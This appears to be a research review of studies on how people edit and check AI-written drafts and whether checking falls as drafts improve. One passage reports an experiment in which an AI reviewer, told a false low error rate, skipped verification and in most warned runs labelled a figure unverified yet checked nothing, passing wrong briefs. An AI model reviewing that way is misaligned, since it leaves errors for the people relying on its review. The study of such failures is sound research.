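An experiment on agents' changes would need a unit other than the line or the token, such as a behaviour that the finished system must have. A researcher could list these behaviours, for example "grant requests use the new weekly rents", and plant errors in some of them, including omissions in files that the agent never touched. Reviewers would work with the complete project and its tests. The researcher could then count the faulty behaviours that the reviewers repaired and the working ones that they broke.

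## User studies of editing AI-written text

People who edit AI-written text compare it with a video, a research paper or what they already know, for example, because they can't test it by running it, as programmers can with code. Researchers have recorded this editing in great detail, sometimes down to single keystrokes, but they seem to have checked much less often which errors remained afterward.

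### Describing videos from scratch and from drafts

In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, Do and colleagues asked 30 people with no experience of audio description to describe five YouTube videos of about two minutes each. Two were cooking videos, and the others were a clip from the animated film *Tangled*, a neuroscience lesson and an origami tutorial. Each person described one cooking video from scratch and edited AI drafts for the other four. Two of the drafts were poor and two were better.

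GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now well out of date, wrote both kinds of draft. For the poor drafts, the researchers told it only to describe the scene. For the better ones, they also gave it professional guidelines, a transcript of the soundtrack and the descriptions of earlier scenes, then had it shorten its descriptions to fit gaps in the dialogue. Participants saw the drafts labelled only as versions A and B.

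| | From scratch | Poor draft | Better draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 38.4 min | 31.0 min | 13.9 min |
| Mean time, easy videos only | 38.4 min | 30.0 min | 14.0 min |
| Workload, easy videos only (0–100) | 42 | 37 | 29 |
| Deletions per session | – | 11.3 | 1.1 |
| Text edits per session | – | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| Changes of start time per session | – | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Insertions per session | – | 1.9 | 0.2 |

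Nobody wrote from scratch for the harder videos, because the sessions would have become too long. The figures for easy videos aren't fully comparable either, since they include *Tangled*, which everyone edited from a draft.

The better drafts clearly saved time compared with the poor ones (p < 0.001 across all videos). The evidence that the poor drafts saved any time is weaker, because the published p-value of 0.032 matches a one-sided test and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.06. Four participants said that a low-quality draft could take more work than starting from scratch.

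With both kinds of draft, just over four in five deleted clips repeated another clip nearby. Only 3% of the clips deleted from poor drafts were false, and none of those deleted from better drafts were. The neuroscience lesson inflates the average number of deletions from poor drafts. Its poor draft had 63 clips, compared with 12 in the better one, and accounted for 64% of all deletions from poor drafts. On the other four videos, editors of poor drafts made roughly six deletions per session.

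When editors added clips to poor drafts, they mostly described missing actions, such as a character slipping through a window. They also moved clips to match what was on the screen, split long descriptions and merged short ones. In the cooking videos, some turned descriptions into instructions. One editor changed "Oil is added" to "Add 1/2 tbs oil", which altered the tone but also supplied a missing quantity, so counting it only as a style edit would leave out the repair.

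A newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, suggested labels for the edits that needed judgement, and two researchers reviewed those labels. Because the researchers were themselves correcting an AI draft, their agreement with the model's labels is weaker evidence than independent coding would have been.

### Errors that editors kept or introduced

The better drafts contained subtle errors that most editors kept. Only one of 13 editors corrected a wrong angle in the origami instructions. The neuroscience draft described a circle around the centre of a neuron, but the circle in the video was around the centre of the dendrites, the branches that receive signals. Only two of 15 editors revised this, and one of them just deleted the word "center", which made the description vaguer but not clearly right. Participants did correct another origami error, a diagonal fold that should have been horizontal.

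Both drafts for one of the cooking videos left out an instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder, though it appeared prominently on the screen. This omission allows a comparison between people who had a draft and people who did not.

| Starting point | Included the baking powder |
|---|---|
| From scratch | 14 of 16 |
| Better draft | 5 of 8 |
| Poor draft | 1 of 6 |

Even with such small groups, the difference between writing from scratch and editing the poor draft is unlikely to be due to chance, though the difference between writing from scratch and editing the better draft could be. Do and colleagues note that editors of the poor draft had far more to correct, which may have distracted them from the video. They may also have treated the draft as a guide to what needed describing. Drafts did influence wording, since one editor who added a missing action in *Tangled* still called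 Rapunzel "the woman", as the draft did.

Some edits introduced new errors. The editor who reworked the description of chili sauce called it ketchup, although the video showed only an unidentified red sauce. Others described thoughts that nobody could see, such as a character's fear that a sleeping man might wake. Traditional guidelines discourage such interpretation, though some recent researchers defend it. After any change to the text, the editing software also set the clip to pause the video, and some editors left this setting on even when the new text would have fitted without a pause.

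The study's main limitation is that nobody evaluated the finished descriptions, so it is unclear whether the 14-minute versions were better or worse than the 38-minute ones, or how many errors remained in total. Do and colleagues found the errors above by examining particular clips, so one in 13 and two in 15 are not overall hit rates. The participants were also novices aged 22 to 35 working in a single session. A professional describer who reviewed the neuroscience draft did spot the misplaced circle.

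### Editing scientific abstracts

In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) kept an excerpt from the source paper on screen throughout so that editors could compare the draft with it. They recruited 300 people with a background in computer science and analysed the work of 297, each of whom edited three abstracts of published papers. Some received the original abstracts and others received versions by GPT-4o. Within each group, only some learned whether a person or an AI had written the text. Participants earned $15, plus another $15 if reviewers accepted one of their three abstracts, chosen at random.

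| Abstract written by | Editor told the source? | Mean edit distance | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | 310 characters | 73.0% |
| Human | Yes | 248 characters | 73.6% |
| AI | No | 245 characters | 70.6% |
| AI | Yes | 211 characters | 77.3% |

When the source was hidden, people made smaller edits to AI abstracts than to human ones (p = 0.029). They also rated the AI abstracts as slightly more readable, and people who found an abstract readable changed it less. Those with doctorates instead made larger edits to the AI abstracts. Hazra and colleagues suggest that experienced writers recognise the quirks of AI text, while others take fluency as a sign of quality. That is plausible, but people with a master's degree or a doctorate accounted for only 37% of the editing sessions in a later analysis, so the group with doctorates must have been small.

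When people knew the source, the difference between AI and human abstracts shrank to 37 characters and could be due to chance. The t-tests treat each abstract as a separate observation, although each editor contributed up to three. Some people habitually rewrite more than others, so the published p-values are probably too low.

Three reviewers compared each edited abstract with the paper's original on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 meant the two were equally good. A score above 50 counted as a vote to accept, and an abstract needed two votes to be accepted. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly between the four groups.

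This rule penalises leaving good text alone. If someone editing an original abstract changed nothing, reviewers would be comparing two identical texts, and a consistent reviewer would give a score of 50, which counts as a rejection.

Hazra and colleagues also found that abstracts with larger edits were more likely to be accepted. They suggest that editing effort helps explain why AI abstracts did somewhat better when editors knew the source. But editors who knew the source made smaller edits on average than those who didn't, so edit size can't explain the higher acceptance rate. The editors who knew may have chosen their changes better, or the difference may be due to chance (p = 0.081).

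Neither edit distance nor acceptance measures whether the finished abstracts were accurate. Reviewers saw the original abstract but not the excerpt, so they could notice a claim that contradicted the original but could hardly check a detail that appeared only in the AI version.

### Rewriting text that was already good

Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, analysed the keystrokes from the same experiment, so their results are not independent evidence. They excluded 22 sessions in which people appeared to have used AI help, leaving 869. They divided each session into bursts of editing and scored the text before and after each burst on 25 automated measures of style, such as how clearly a sentence shows who does what.

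Editing improved the weakest passages, particularly when people replaced words instead of adding or restructuring text. But passages that began in the top quarter got worse on average, whatever kind of edit people made. Over whole abstracts, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The AI abstracts became more concise but less clear about who did what, and no other change was significant.

Needless rewriting seems to have damaged the strong passages, but the scores may exaggerate the damage. A passage with an unusually high score has more room to fall than to rise, so almost any edit will tend to lower it. When Da Silva and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 edit the abstracts, the weak ones also improved, while the strong ones gained little and lost some coherence. The measures also don't assess factual accuracy, so an author may lose points for adding a necessary qualification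 to a clear sentence.

The human-written abstracts in the original experiment give better evidence of needless change. Leading conferences had already published them, yet editors changed them the most. When editors learned that a person had written the abstracts, the average edit shrank by 62 characters (p = 0.045). Since the abstracts were the same, at least some of the extra changes were probably optional, although a promised bonus gave editors a reason to change something.

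When people knew that an abstract was written by AI, they edited it slightly less overall, though the difference could be due to chance. Among people with at least a master's degree, the share of editing bursts that restructured the text fell by 16 percentage points, and the share that replaced words rose by 19. Da Silva and colleagues attribute this shift to a stigma against AI text, but it could also mean that these editors were looking for different faults.

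The video describers occasionally made needless changes too. Of the ten clips they inserted into better drafts, seven only moved or reworded information already in the draft. Such changes probably took little time, and some may have made the narration easier to follow.

### Freelance writers and students

The evidence is weaker for professional writers, who might be expected to repair more than novices. *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (Ivanova, Fedorova and Artemova, 2025) surveyed 301 freelancers, 73% of whom used chatbots. Their main complaints were unnatural language, factual errors and invented references.

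In a separate task, 36 of the writers used a chatbot to draft an advertisement for a local event, mostly in languages other than English, and then edited it. The average similarity between draft and final text was 0.84, and writers made only minor edits to 58% of the drafts. Some of those edits fixed important problems. One writer replaced a Ukrainian phrase that made no sense, another corrected a false claim about food customs during Ramadan, and a third changed the level of formality in a German advertisement.

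These reports can't show how many errors remained, because each writer described only the problems they noticed. Six of the 36 writers said their draft needed almost no editing, which could mean that the draft was good or that they missed its errors. Ivanova and colleagues also invited writers partly because those writers had given AI low ratings in their languages, and only 36 of the 120 invited took part.

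Two other studies classify edits without checking what errors remain. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), writers sorted their edits of AI text into seven categories and scored its quality before and after, so they may well have favoured their own versions. *Exploring EFL Secondary Students' AI-generated Text Editing While Composition Writing* (2025) groups edits by school students learning English, partly by where the new text came from. When a student replaces a chatbot's sentence with their own, the edit gets the same code whether it repairs an error, makes a needless change or introduces a new error.

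### Which errors editors repair

The examples from these studies suggest that repair depends largely on what an editor has to do to notice the error.

| Problem in the draft | What editors did | What it took to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Two clips repeat each other | Removed the repeats, which accounted for over 80% of deletions | Reading the draft |
| A phrase makes no sense, or the tone is wrong | Some freelance writers fixed it | Knowing the language well |
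| An instruction shown on the screen is missing | 5 of 8 added it to the better draft, 1 of 6 to the poor one | Comparing the draft with the video |
| The paper turns by 45 degrees instead of 90 | 1 of 13 corrected it | Judging an angle in the video |
| The circle is around the wrong part of the neuron | 2 of 15 revised it | Watching closely or knowing some anatomy |
| An unidentified red sauce is called chili sauce | One editor called it ketchup | Noticing that nothing in the video identified it |

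An editor who only reads the draft can notice repetition and awkward wording, but has no reason to question a wrong angle, because the sentence is still fluent and consistent with everything around it. In Lijo's cost model, such an error has a long detection time (κ), even though correcting it takes a few keystrokes.

Some omissions are harder to find than others. An editor can easily spot a missing measurement when the video displays it, but may have to reread an entire long document to find what its summary left out. Facts that need an outside source also vary in how hard they are to check. The writer who corrected the claim about Ramadan presumably knew the customs already. Someone without that knowledge would first have to suspect the claim, which may be why so many of the doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment sent replies containing planted errors.

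The evidence for this pattern is uneven. The figure for repetition is a share of deletions, so it doesn't show how many repeats editors left in. The figures for the angle and the circle are shares of editors, but the researchers may have singled out those errors because so many people had missed them. It would be fairer to list every error in a draft, including the repeats, before anyone edits it, and then record how many editors repaired each one.

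## Whether people check less as drafts improve

Editors make fewer changes to better drafts, as the audio describers did, but better drafts also need fewer changes, so a count of edits doesn't show whether people check less carefully. Even a clear drop in checking could be sensible, because in Lijo's cost model the best amount of time to spend checking falls as errors become rarer. Whether people check less as drafts improve is therefore a separate question from whether they cut back more than the lower risk justifies.

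The share of errors that people catch isn't enough to answer the second question. If the housing analyst catches 90% of errors when one brief in ten contains an error, and 60% when one in a hundred does, the share of faulty briefs she sends out still falls from 1% to 0.4%. She has cut back too far only if the harm from the extra errors she misses by checking less outweighs the time she saves.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

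The best-known experiment on the question is Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to each screen 44 applications for a software engineering job, judging only the applicants' mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew which applicants were good at maths.

Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with an AI system that was right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time, and told those with AI how accurate their system was. They practised on the first 12 applications with feedback, and the main results come from the other 32. He measured effort by the seconds they spent on each application and by their clicks to open sections such as the applicant's education. The table adds his estimated differences to the average for recruiters without AI.

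| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI. The title's image of people falling asleep fits these results poorly, because the most noticeable effect is the extra time people spent with the weaker AI. Clicks did not differ significantly, so recruiters with the weaker AI may have spent that time weighing the same information against a recommendation they doubted.

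The evidence that the weaker AI led to better decisions is thin. The difference in correct decisions is one percentage point (p = 0.52). The difference is larger on the confidence-weighted scale, but the p-value is 0.06, or 0.05 with further controls. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time. He also points out that the two descriptions differed in wording as well as in the percentage. Dell'Acqua told one group that their AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and told the other that theirs had performed "well" and made "some".

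Collins's most important point is that the 85%-accurate AI would have done better without the recruiters, who were right only 74% of the time. They must have rejected a correct recommendation in at least 11 of every 100 applications. According to the published figures, they followed 74% of the recommendations, which implies that they rejected about half of the wrong ones and a fifth of the correct ones. If so, about 18 of their 26 mistakes per 100 applications were underreliance, meaning they rejected a correct recommendation. Unlike the minimum of 11, this breakdown is rough, because the same calculation for the 75%-accurate AI implies that recruiters rejected 95% of its wrong recommendations, which seems too high.

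Recruiters with the near-perfect AI also checked too much. They knew it was right more than 99% of the time, but spent 19 seconds on each application and made the wrong decision in 15% of cases.

Whether the group with the 85% AI should have worked longer depends on what accuracy was worth to them. They received their usual hourly fee, which averaged $40, and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Ten more seconds on each of the 32 applications would have taken over five minutes, worth about $3.60 at that rate. If the bonus rose in proportion to accuracy, each extra percentage point would have earned them 20 cents.

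Dell'Acqua's formal model allows for this kind of calculation. An AI system sends a signal about each applicant, and the person can either follow it or pay a fixed cost to find out the truth. Suppose half the applicants are good and checking one costs a tenth as much as a wrong decision. The model then gives these results:

| AI alone is right | Applications the person checks | Final decisions that are wrong |
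|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 87.5% | 41% | 1.6% |

The central theoretical result of Dell'Acqua's paper is that the better AI leads to more wrong decisions. The person in the model still acts sensibly. If a wrong decision counts as a loss of 1, the combined loss from checking and mistakes falls from 0.090 to 0.056 per application. The better AI does harm only if mistakes hurt the employer much more than they hurt the person, as in Huang and colleagues' model. Dell'Acqua also assumes that checking always reveals the truth, but his recruiters were right only 72% of the time without AI.

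The paper still does not appear to have been published in a journal. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a recent summary from the AI Institute at Harvard Business School, where Dell'Acqua works, cites it as a 2022 working paper and calls the results "clear and striking". That description is fair for the time measurements but not for accuracy.

### Cheaper checks and higher stakes

If people cut back on checking for sensible reasons, they should check more when checking is easy or when they have more to lose from a mistake. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested both predictions with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI system suggested one. The suggestions were right 80% of the time throughout, so these experiments don't show how people respond to better AI.

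When people saw only the AI's suggested exit, they accepted more wrong exits in medium mazes than in small ones. To check a suggestion, they had to solve the maze, which took more effort when it was larger. Showing the AI's path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest, which measured 50 squares by 50. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely would see the error.

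Showing the path helped only when it was easy to follow. When Vasconcelos and colleagues wrote it out as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted about as many wrong exits as they did with no path. In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong exits.

The researchers paid 114 people one cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Participants accepted fewer wrong exits in the 50-cent half.

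In terms of Lijo's model, people responded in the right direction to both the time needed to find an error (κ) and the loss from missing it (c), but that doesn't show that they checked the right amount. In most of the experiments they received a flat $4 for about 20 minutes of work, so accepting a suggestion that was probably right may have been reasonable in a huge maze. The researchers would still count each wrong exit that participants accepted as overreliance.

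### When errors become rare

Better drafts make errors rarer, and people tend to miss a larger share of rare things. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 with visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects. When they cut the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Misses still fell overall, from 3.5 to 0.3 per hundred trials.

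*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists, airport security staff and drivers, not only in laboratory volunteers, and describes it as stubborn. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes such screening from the tasks in older vigilance research, in which people watched for signals that soon disappeared. A medical image, like a draft, stays on the screen until the person checking it moves on.

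It is less clear why people miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies. Forcing people to respond more slowly did not work, which suggests that they don't miss targets simply because they hurry. The only remedy that worked was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms, so at least part of the improvement may have come from a lower criterion instead of better sensitivity.

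In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches in which 10% or 50% of trials had a target, and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. For changing displays, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* offers another explanation, roughly that rare targets have to stand out more before people respond to them. Both explanations suggest that people can miss rare errors even if they spend enough time looking.

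*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward than others, but when rarity and reward conflicted, rarity had the stronger effect. This is some evidence against the idea that people miss rare targets purely because they are sensibly saving effort, since people who weighed effort against reward perfectly would look harder for rare targets if the reward were large enough.

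A weapon in these suitcase images looks different from a shoe, but a wrong rent in a draft looks like any other rent until someone checks it against the official table. The analyst's main decision is whether to open that table, which has no real equivalent in visual search.

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* reports an experiment that is closer to checking AI output. People searched images for target letters with the help of boxes that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. As the boxes became more accurate, people answered faster and did better overall, but they became more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter. When the model was poor, people who recognised this caught more of its errors than people who overestimated it.

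This experiment did vary the quality of the output. People seem to have examined the boxes less carefully as the boxes improved, which supports a yes to the first question. Overall performance still rose, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer the poorer model. It also doesn't show how people treat a draft they can repair.

### An experiment on AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of his model's predictions on AI reviewers, with no human participants. The results show what happens when a reviewer with known costs is given a true or false error rate, but they are not evidence about how people check drafts.

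Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model, reviewed one-page briefs by another Anthropic model. Each brief had nine financial figures, and Lijo had put a single wrong figure into some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking a whole brief took nine lookups. Under its instructions, each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error wasted 10 hours, so checking everything saved time overall if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong (27 minutes out of 600).

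When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of its reviews. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 5%, it checked everything in just over half of them, and from 10% upwards it always checked everything. The reviewer could have done slightly better with partial checks. In a separate test, a single lookup caught 32% of the wrong figures. At the 5% rate, one lookup would have saved about four minutes per draft compared with checking everything or nothing.

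Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts, 30% of which were wrong. When he told it the true rate, it let no wrong figures through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. Based on the times given in its instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to errors.

"Complacency" is the wrong word for this result, because the reviewer acted sensibly on false information. At an error rate of 3%, checking every line would not have been worthwhile. The reviewer also corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it.

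A warning made little difference. In a further set of 40 reviews, Lijo gave the false rate of 3% and told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of them, the reviewer described the figure as unverified and then checked nothing. People may respond better. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning made people less likely to adopt an AI system's bias in a simulated medical task.

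The experiment used only one reviewer model, and every error was planted. Lijo had planned to compare planted errors with natural ones, but the drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs.

### What usage logs leave out

Companies that run chatbots and coding agents can use their logs to study how users' checking changes. They can measure how often people question a chatbot's claim or ask it for a source, and how often they let a coding agent act without approving each step.

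Suppose such a log shows that experienced users approve far more actions automatically than new users. They may have become complacent, but they may also have learned which tasks are safe to hand over, or prefer to review all the changes at the end. Some new users will have given up after bad results, so those who remain may be the ones whose tasks suit the agent. The agent may also have improved since they started.

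The log can't separate these possibilities, because it doesn't record which actions were wrong. In the log, a user who stops asking questions because the answers are now reliable looks the same as one who stops because asking is tedious. The log also shows little of what users read.

A company could learn more by releasing a better model to a random half of its users first. Any difference in approvals between the two groups would then come from the model instead of from users' experience. The company would still have to audit a sample of the finished work from both groups to find out whether users had cut back too far on checking.

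### Telling the explanations apart

Four explanations could account for people catching a smaller share of errors as drafts improve, and each makes a different prediction.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Sensible saving of effort | People check more again if a missed error costs them more or if they learn that errors are more common |
| Complacency | People check too little even when they know the error rate and would bear the cost of a missed error |
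| Fatigue | People check less late in a session, whatever the quality of the drafts, and recover after a break |
| Errors that are harder to see | People check for just as long but find fewer of the errors |

A false belief about an AI system's error rate can look like complacency, but it needs a different remedy. Lijo notes that published experiments can't distinguish people who trust the system too much from people who have little to lose from a mistake. He suggests varying the stakes or telling participants the error rate.

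Dell'Acqua's experiment offers a little evidence on fatigue. Recruiters with the AI that was 75% accurate spent 12.5 seconds longer on each application than the group without AI in the first half of the test, and 7.8 seconds longer in the second half. Their advantage in accuracy hardly changed. The difference in time may have shrunk because they tired or because they learned to work faster.

For text, a plausible explanation is that the remaining errors are harder to see, because better models probably make fewer obvious mistakes. Omissions are one kind of error that is hard to see. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 300 people to plan events such as a camping trip, and randomly gave about half of them an AI plan with three important steps removed. People with the AI plan supplied 17.9% of those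 steps, while people who planned on their own supplied 24.7%.

People's confidence in the AI system didn't predict how many of these steps they included, so excessive trust is not an obvious explanation. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that people failed to check the plan thoroughly. Alternatively, people who start from a full list may think of fewer ideas themselves, however carefully they read it. The AI plans still made the finished plans more complete overall, with 55.5% of the steps in a model answer compared with 43.5% without them. Because every AI plan had gaps, the experiment doesn't show whether people would have checked a better one less.

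An experiment with the charity's rent briefs could separate the four explanations. Each participant would check 50 briefs. One group's set would include ten briefs with an error, and the other group's would include two. Those two would also be among the first group's ten, and both groups would see one early in the session and one late. If the second group caught fewer of the two shared errors, the difficulty of the errors couldn't be the reason, because both groups would have seen the same ones. Comparing the early brief with the late one would show the effect of fatigue, if the researchers swapped the order of the two briefs for half the participants.

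The researchers would tell a random half of each group the true error rate and ask the others to estimate it. They would also vary how much pay participants lost for missing an error. If people checked more once they knew the rate, the problem would be false beliefs about it, and if they checked more when they had more to lose, the problem would be low stakes.

Complacency is harder to measure because the researchers need to know how much checking would have been worthwhile. They could tell a separate group how many minutes to spend on each brief, which would show how many errors each extra minute catches. People who knew the error rate, faced a real penalty and still stopped when another minute of checking was worthwhile would be checking too little. The same group could also check briefs with natural errors from older and newer AI systems, spending the same time on each, to test whether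 the newer systems' errors are harder to see.

If one group caught the error in a particular brief 80% of the time and the other 60%, the experiment would need about 80 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Testing the effects of the stakes and the stated error rate within each group would take several times as many people.

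## Trials that measure both time saved and errors left

Even people who catch most of the errors in an AI draft may be better off working without it. To find out, researchers have to compare working with and without drafts on both the time taken and the errors left in the finished work. Most trials measure time carefully but hardly count the errors.

Lijo illustrates the problem with two analysts who get the same AI-written brief, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. The first checks the draft against company accounts, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second reads the draft, likes it and sends it off after six minutes. The second analyst looks better on time alone, but saved the extra 28 minutes by leaving both wrong figures for someone else to find.

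An auditor also has to examine the finished work of people without AI, because they make mistakes too. Errors in 8% of AI-assisted briefs would be a good result if analysts without AI left errors in 12% of theirs.

### Faster writing with unchecked facts

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports an early 2023 trial in which Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals two writing tasks from their own occupations, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. A random half could use ChatGPT for the second task. Three evaluators from the same occupation then graded each text from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

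People without access to ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average. Those with access took 11 minutes (about 40%) less, and the quality of their texts was 18% higher. The effect of actually using ChatGPT is probably larger, because a fifth of the people with access chose not to use it and 10–20% of the others used it anyway. People who had done badly on the first task improved their grades and saved time, while those who had done well kept their grades and saved about ten minutes.

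Most participants with access to ChatGPT edited its text little or not at all. 33% said they had submitted its first text unedited, and 53% said they had edited it first. Those who edited worked on the text for an average of 3.3 minutes after pasting it in, though most took two minutes or less. Noy and Zhang describe most of these edits as superficial, such as replacing a placeholder or rearranging a sentence.

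The share of unedited texts is uncertain. Noy and Zhang put it at 68% in a March 2023 working paper, about twice the published figure, and both figures rely on participants' own reports. Editing time is better evidence that people edited little. It was about three minutes in both versions of the paper, and it comes from copies of each text that the researchers' software saved every minute.

Participants who spent longer on ChatGPT's text after pasting it in got no higher grades, and ChatGPT users as a group scored no higher than unedited ChatGPT output. The edits may have achieved nothing, or the grades may not have reflected useful repairs, because Noy and Zhang chose tasks that didn't depend on precise facts, partly because checking every claim would have cost too much. If a participant had corrected an invented statistic, an evaluator who didn't look it up would have had no reason to give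 a higher grade.

The payment scheme gave participants little reason to look for such errors. Some earned an extra $3 for a grade of 6 or 7, and they saved about as much time with ChatGPT as people without that bonus. That makes sense if more editing wouldn't have raised their grades. A penalty for each false statement might have led participants to edit for much longer. Noy and Zhang expect fact-checking to reduce the time saved in real work.

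### A business case with one right answer

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) counted wrong answers in one half of a trial with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The consultants worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an introduction to prompt writing. GPT-4 is now far behind current models, so the results are most useful for what they show about measurement.

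About half the consultants worked through 18 tasks on designing and launching a new shoe. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had checked beforehand that GPT-4 handled these tasks well. With AI, consultants reached the last task 22–28% sooner, and their grades were 30–34% higher. Graders with experience in footwear design later found a similar improvement, which makes it less likely that polished business prose alone had impressed the original graders. But these grades, like those in the writing trial, don't show how many false statements remained.

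The other consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential to grow. Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without substantial human guidance. The company's spreadsheet looked complete, but notes from interviews with its staff contained details that changed the answer. Because only one recommendation was right, the researchers could count the wrong ones in all three groups.

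| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Mean time | 37.7 min | 30.9 min | 26.2 min |
| Coherence rating (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Lijo uses the first two rows to calculate the break-even error cost, the later cost of one error above which the time saved no longer pays. For the group with prompting guidance it is

$$\lambda^*=\frac{37.7-26.2}{0.845-0.600}=\frac{11.5}{0.245}\approx 47\text{ minutes}$$

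For the group with GPT-4 alone, the break-even correction time is about 49 minutes. AI was worth using on this case only if someone could correct a wrong recommendation within about 47 minutes, which is roughly a quarter longer than the unaided consultants spent on the entire case. The estimate is imprecise, since the published standard errors imply a range of about 27 to 81 minutes if the two differences vary independently. But a company that invests in the wrong brand will lose far more than even 81 minutes of work is worth.

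Graders rated the work of consultants with AI as more coherent, although 40% of those with prompting guidance gave the wrong recommendation, compared with 15.5% of those without AI. The graders didn't know the right recommendation and judged only how clear, persuasive and well supported each argument was. Wrong recommendations also got higher ratings when the consultant had used AI. Without the error rates, Dell'Acqua and colleagues would have concluded that AI made consultants both faster and better at this case.

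The consultants had no reason to hurry, because BCG doesn't reward speed once work arrives on time and the trial's incentives depended on performance, with a small effect on the annual bonuses of the best and worst participants. They may have stopped early because the AI's analysis looked finished. Those with prompting guidance stopped earliest and made the most errors, although the difference in errors between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08). If the difference is real, the guidance may have made people more confident in the AI's answers without making them better at checking them.

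The researchers chose this single case because the model fails on it, so the results can't show how often AI misleads consultants in general. Because the trial also gave no credit for partial repairs, its error rates don't show how much repairing the consultants did.

### Code that has to pass review

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports an early trial on a narrow task, in which programmers had to write a web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible, some of them with GitHub Copilot. According to Lijo, those with Copilot took 56% less time, and their success rate was seven percentage points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Success meant passing tests that the programmers could see while they worked, so the trial couldn't detect faults outside those tests.

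Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, used real work instead. They ran the trial at METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, with 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks their projects needed and forecast how long each would take. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and the Claude models of early 2025.

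Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had shortened it by 20%. People can therefore be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them. The developers also reported the task times themselves, after each task, but they didn't have to guess how long the same task would have taken under the other condition.

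Becker and colleagues accounted for quality by measuring the time until the code was ready for the project to accept. Another developer usually reviewed each change, and the total included time spent on any corrections. This is a reasonable alternative to an audit, because both groups have to meet roughly the same standard and poor code adds to the recorded time. But a reviewer can miss a fault, and the recorded time doesn't include fixing it later. Becker and colleagues say that accepted changes rarely contain mistakes in projects with such high standards. That is plausible, but counting the mistakes would be stronger evidence.

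The closest thing to an error count in the data is the time developers spent on corrections after review, which doesn't account for errors the reviewers missed. Across the 230 tasks with this time recorded, Lijo found that it averaged 14.9 minutes with AI and 9.7 without. The difference of about five minutes could be due to chance (95% interval −0.6 to 12.1 minutes).

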